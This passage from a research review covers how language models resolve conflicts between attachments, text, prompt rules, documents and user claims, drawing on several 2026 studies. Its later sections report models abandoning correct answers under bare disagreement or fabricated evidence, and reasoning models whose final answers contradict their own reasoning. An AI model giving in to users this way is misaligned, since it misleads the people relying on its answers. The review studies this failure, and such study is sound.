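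$$\Delta A = A(\text{text, then attachment}) - A(\text{attachment, then text})$$

The table gives $A$ as a percentage for one of the two image sets and one of the two speech sets. The model chose between an option from the attachment and one from the text.

| Model | Attachment | No text | Attachment first | Attachment last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Image | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | Image | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
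| Pixtral-12B | Image | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Speech | 98.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Speech | 99.4 | 42.7 | 53.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Speech | 97.9 | 27.3 | 53.3 |

Putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that matched it in all 12 combinations of model and test set, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. But three of the six models in the table still matched the attachment less than half the time, so order accounts for only part of their preference for text.

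Order mattered mainly when the two sources disagreed. When the text was unrelated to the attachment, swapping their order changed accuracy by −2.1 to +5.8 points. In the experiments with documents, order also had a large effect when the documents opposed each other and little effect when the other evidence was neutral.

Small models favoured the first of two medical documents, but here they favoured whichever source came last. The position of the question may explain the difference. The question came before the medical documents but after the attachment and the text, so in both cases the models favoured the source next to it.

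Li and colleagues tested several other explanations for the advantage of coming last. To see whether models prefer later text, they replaced the image with a correct description and swapped the order of the correct and false descriptions. The effect of coming last ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, so a general preference for later text can't alone explain why the image always did better when it came last. They acknowledge that this preference may still contribute, and in at least one case the effect with text alone was larger than any effect with images.

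They also put 64 or 256 meaningless tokens between the image and the text. This increased the order effect in five of six combinations and reduced it in the other. The paper lists distance among the explanations it rules out, but the result fits the idea that a source has more influence when it is closer to the question. The added tokens move the first source further from the question, which should widen the gap between the two orders.

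The answer format doesn't seem to cause the order effect, which was 33.3 points when Qwen2-Audio answered in its own words and 27.5 when it chose between two options.

When the prompt told models to prioritise the image if the description conflicted with it, the order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size. Telling a model which source to trust therefore doesn't make it insensitive to order, though it may still make the model choose that source more often. For example, if the instruction raised the share of answers matching the image from 30% to 60% with the image first, and from 45% to 75% with the image last, the gap between the two orders would still be 15 points, or 100% of the original effect.

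The position of the instructions can matter more than the position of the evidence. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model relied more on the text when the image came last, the opposite of the result here. But in its prompts, the task instructions and a warning about the text moved with the text. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 807 questions. Moving the image last lowered the share of answers matching the image by 28.6 percentage points when the instructions moved too, and raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed at the start.

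All six models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### A new meaning for a familiar word

A rule in the prompt can conflict with what a model learned in training, much as a false document can. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models rules that assigned new meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns, then asked them to translate sentences containing those nouns into English. One rule changed the meaning of the word for "programmer" to "apple". Some sentences suited the old meaning, such as one about employment, and others suited the new one, such as one about ripeness.

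The models applied the new meaning in 75.07% of translations and kept the familiar one in 19.01%. A fifth of the prompts told the model to ignore the rule, so the first figure isn't the rate at which the models followed instructions. The models still applied the new meaning in 59.70% of those cases, compared with 84.46% when the prompt told them to use it even against standard Mandarin. Without the prompts that said to ignore the rule, they applied it in 78.9% of translations on average.

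Several effects resemble those with documents, and a reader who weighs evidence should show all of them. The models applied the rule less often to common words (70.92%) than to rare ones (78.97%), which fits the finding that familiar facts are harder to override. They also applied it more often when the new meaning suited the sentence (85.86%) than when the old one did (64.29%). Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced the overall rate to 57.34%.

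Wu and colleagues put one or more copies of the rule in a row between the task instruction and the sentence, and the number of copies had little effect.

| Copies of the rule | Translations that applied it (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 75.07 |
| Two | 75.48 |
| Three | 73.23 |
| Five | 71.65 |

Placement mattered more. With two copies, moving one to after the sentence raised the rate from 75.48% to 84.22%. Putting one copy before the task instruction and the other after the sentence raised it to 86.56%. Adding a third copy between those two didn't raise it further (85.24%). But splitting the two copies this way also made models apply the rule more often even when the prompt said to ignore it, in 77.83% of cases compared with 61.94% when both copies came before the sentence.

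In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, showing one table twice moved models about 30 points towards its value. The results may differ because the prompts there contained two equally plausible values, so repetition could decide between them, while the prompts here contained no competing definition. Some models also had almost no room to increase. Gemma 3 27B, for example, applied the rule 97.97% of the time with a single copy. But that can't explain why seven of the nine models applied the rule less often with five copies than with one.

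Reasoning made GPT-5.5 follow the instruction to ignore the rule but made Qwen3-8B disregard it, which fits the training-and-task view. When told to ignore the rule, GPT-5.5 applied it 29.08% of the time without reasoning and never with reasoning. With reasoning, it still applied the rule in more than 99% of the other prompts. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's overall rate of applying the rule from 56.68% to 98.63%, so the model must have applied it nearly every time even when told not to.

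### How a user states a belief

Users often tell a model what they believe, and their wording affects whether its answer agrees with them. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. The analysis covered 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and, for each model, included only facts it had learned.

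After each claim, the researchers asked one yes/no question about the false answer (London) and one about the true answer (Paris), so that a model that tends to say yes to everything would not appear persuaded. A model counted as accepting the claim only if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and as keeping its own answer only if it did the opposite. The researchers measured how often models accepted the claim as a share of these two outcomes, which is the reverse of the memorization ratio.

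Models agreed more often when the user spoke as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), used a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or cited an authority. Formal language, emotional appeals and suppositions also ranked significantly above chance. Tentative claims, leading questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ranked significantly below chance.

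Some of these differences are reasonable. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is weaker evidence than a statement from the World Factbook. A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" may want the model to answer as if that were true, so agreeing isn't necessarily a mistake. But a childish or emotional tone provides no evidence about French geography, and its effect fits the surface-form view better. The test compared rankings across models, so it shows which wordings were consistently more persuasive but not by how much.

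Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer false claims, whereas in the translation study the larger model in every pair applied the new definition more often. These results may be compatible, because a user can change what a word means for the length of a task but can't make London the capital of France by saying so. A model that distinguishes the two cases should accept the definition and reject the claim. Results from translation prompts with an instruction to ignore the rule show that larger models don't always make this distinction well, and Qwen3 models of every size accepted false claims at a high rate.

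It also matters whether a claim comes from a user or a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models the same kinds of claim under both labels. They estimated how many times a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer, then compared the two:

$$\frac{U}{D} = \frac{\text{odds multiplier for a correct user claim}}{\text{odds multiplier for a correct document claim}}$$

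For GPT-4o on school mathematics, the multipliers were 1.18 for users and 2.57 for documents, a user-to-document ratio of 0.46. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, so models usually relied more on documents than on users. The preference was fairly small, with an average ratio of 0.895. Training beyond the base model seems to contribute to this preference, since the Llama models' ratio averaged 1.19 in the base versions and 0.85 in the tuned ones.

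This preference resembles the trust in governments and newspapers that models showed in *Whose Facts Win?*. But a document isn't always more reliable than a user. A patient who says "I stopped taking that tablet last week" may be right even if the tablet is still on their medication list. Most of the models were poor at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, however the claims were labelled.

### When disagreement adds no evidence

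A doctor who tells a model "the discharge reading was 135, I took it myself" gives it much more evidence than a user who says "I think that's wrong". Most studies of user disagreement mix these two kinds of message. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated them by keeping a model's first answer fixed and changing only the user's next message. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 quiz questions, of which it had answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

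| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer the user states, not the objection itself. That is true of corrections, since the model rarely fixed an error unless the user supplied the right answer. The same pattern held across larger models and other question sets. But objecting alone also made this model give up 71 right answers, almost as many as stating a wrong answer did.

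Giving some weight to an objection can be reasonable. If users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of being right after an objection} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{p(\text{objects} \mid \text{right})}{p(\text{objects} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Qwen's odds of being right were 119 to 81, or about 1.47. If users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones, an objection lowers the odds to 0.73, a probability of 42%. The model would then have reason to become less certain or check its answer, but it should switch only if the new answer is more likely to be right. Here, switching cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. A second objection from the same user adds little if it contains nothing new, like the second nurse's copied entry.

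Two reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London describe similar behaviour in leading models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers about climate science from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

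About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before the user offered any evidence. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers. It also doesn't show that plain disagreement is more persuasive than fabricated evidence, because later challenges could only change answers that the first had left unchanged.

A specific false claim usually seems to change more answers than doubt alone. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while asserting something false changed 15% to 34%. Bare disagreement was far more damaging in Tran's experiment, possibly because the model was weaker or because saying that an answer is wrong has a different effect from asking a question.

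A model's final answer can also change when its reasoning doesn't. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models with up to eight turns of pressure. The strongest reasoners most often failed by reaching the right option in their written reasoning, then switching to a wrong final answer. The weighing view doesn't easily explain this, because a model persuaded by new evidence should change its reasoning too. The failure resembles the earlier cases in which models noticed a conflict with a document but still gave its false answer.

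Training may explain why models give in under pressure. *SPINE* (2026), which measures behaviour under sustained pressure, points out that safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, but no equivalent objective teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user. Training models simply to resist users would make them reject valid corrections too. Li, Chu and colleagues instead trained models on a mixture of correct and incorrect claims from users and documents, which made them significantly better at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the rest.
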